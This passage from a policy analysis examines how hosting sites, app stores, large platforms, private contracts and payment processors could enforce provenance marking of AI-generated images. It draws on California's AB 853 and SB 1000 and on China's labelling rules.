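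Government purchasing is therefore a poor substitute for a law if the aim is to keep people from finding unmarked tools. But it can make the government's own pictures easier to verify, and it can produce public test results that other buyers could use.

### Hosting sites and app stores

Rules on distribution can reach small developers that never sell to a government, because they still need somewhere to distribute their work. From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative AI system that omits the hidden disclosures required by state law. *AB 853* (CalMatters, 2025) defines a hosting platform as a website or app that lets Californians download a system's source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hugging Face and GitHub seem to fit this definition.

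The rule covers some of the open-weight tools that procurement does not reach, but it is weakened by applying only to sites that act "knowingly", a word absent from earlier drafts. A site that never checks its models may not know which ones leave images unmarked, so the law gives it a reason not to check. A site would find it harder to claim ignorance after receiving a complaint with sample images. Legislators also dropped a proposed ban on offering tools designed mainly to remove the disclosures.

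It is also unclear what a host should check. A site could remove a package that produces unmarked images by default, but users can often still run a compliant package's model without its watermarking code. Many shared files are small add-ons that teach an existing model to depict a particular person, and the law does not say whether an add-on counts as a system.

The threat to hosting sites is also weak. The rule that makes each day a new violation names providers, large platforms and camera makers but not hosting sites, according to the text of SB 1000 in CalMatters (2026). So a site that ignored a complaint for a year might owe a single penalty of $5,000, unless a court counted each model or each download as a violation.

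An ordinary app store would probably fall outside California's definition if it offers only apps that send prompts to a model on a remote server, because users download neither the model's source code nor its weights. China's labelling measures directly require app stores to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check the developer's labelling materials before listing it. A similar duty elsewhere could reach many small providers through Apple and Google. It would not affect websites, and a store that checked only documents could still list an app whose marks didn't work.

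### Large platforms

California's rules for large platforms also begin on 1 January 2027. They cover social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and services that let users message more than 100 people at once, if they have had more than two million unique monthly users. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the state's overall plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and displaying the labels prominently. Platforms would do better to avoid the word "fake", since readers already tend to take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

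The legislature revised the duties in September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters (2026), a platform must do the following:

- detect provenance data in the content it distributes
- show clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera
- let users inspect the data
- avoid knowingly removing the data when people upload, share or download content, as far as this is technically feasible.

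The last duty should help signed metadata survive uploads, and the second would let users see the information even when they have no suspicions about a picture. A platform may let people download the record only in a format that they can't easily attach to unrelated content, which should make forgery harder.

But the duties cover only data that follows or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA records should qualify, but a company's private watermark probably doesn't. If these rules had applied to X in January 2026, it would have had to show the C2PA record in Weber's picture of Maduro if the file still had one. A screenshot would have kept only the SynthID watermark, which X probably would not have had to look for.

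The revised text might narrow this gap, because it also covers provenance data "otherwise associated with" content. That could include a stored C2PA record that a platform retrieves through the watermark. The law does not explicitly cover such records, and a platform could retrieve them only through watermarks it can read.

### Private contracts

Companies can also demand marks from each other, and a marking law gives them a reason to. If the three-person company in Ghent relied on a large developer's watermark, it would want a contract requiring the developer to ensure that the watermark meets the Act's tests, keep the detector running, and pay the company's costs if either fails. A company that small will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. A newspaper group or a large photo library has more bargaining power and could refuse pictures that arrive without a signed record.

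California uses software licences as a means of enforcement. According to Morrison Foerster, if a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed its system so that it no longer complies, SB 1000 gives the provider 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If it does neither or sends no report, the provider must inform the attorney general.

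This is much faster than a regulator's investigation, but the provider doesn't have to monitor anyone. The provider also has to know who the licensee is, and a developer that puts its model online for anonymous download usually won't know.

Payment companies may have more influence over the sites that host such models. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people after pressure from payment processors. No payment company is known to have made a similar demand about watermarks. Such a demand could affect sites that never sell to a government, but not sites that take no payments.
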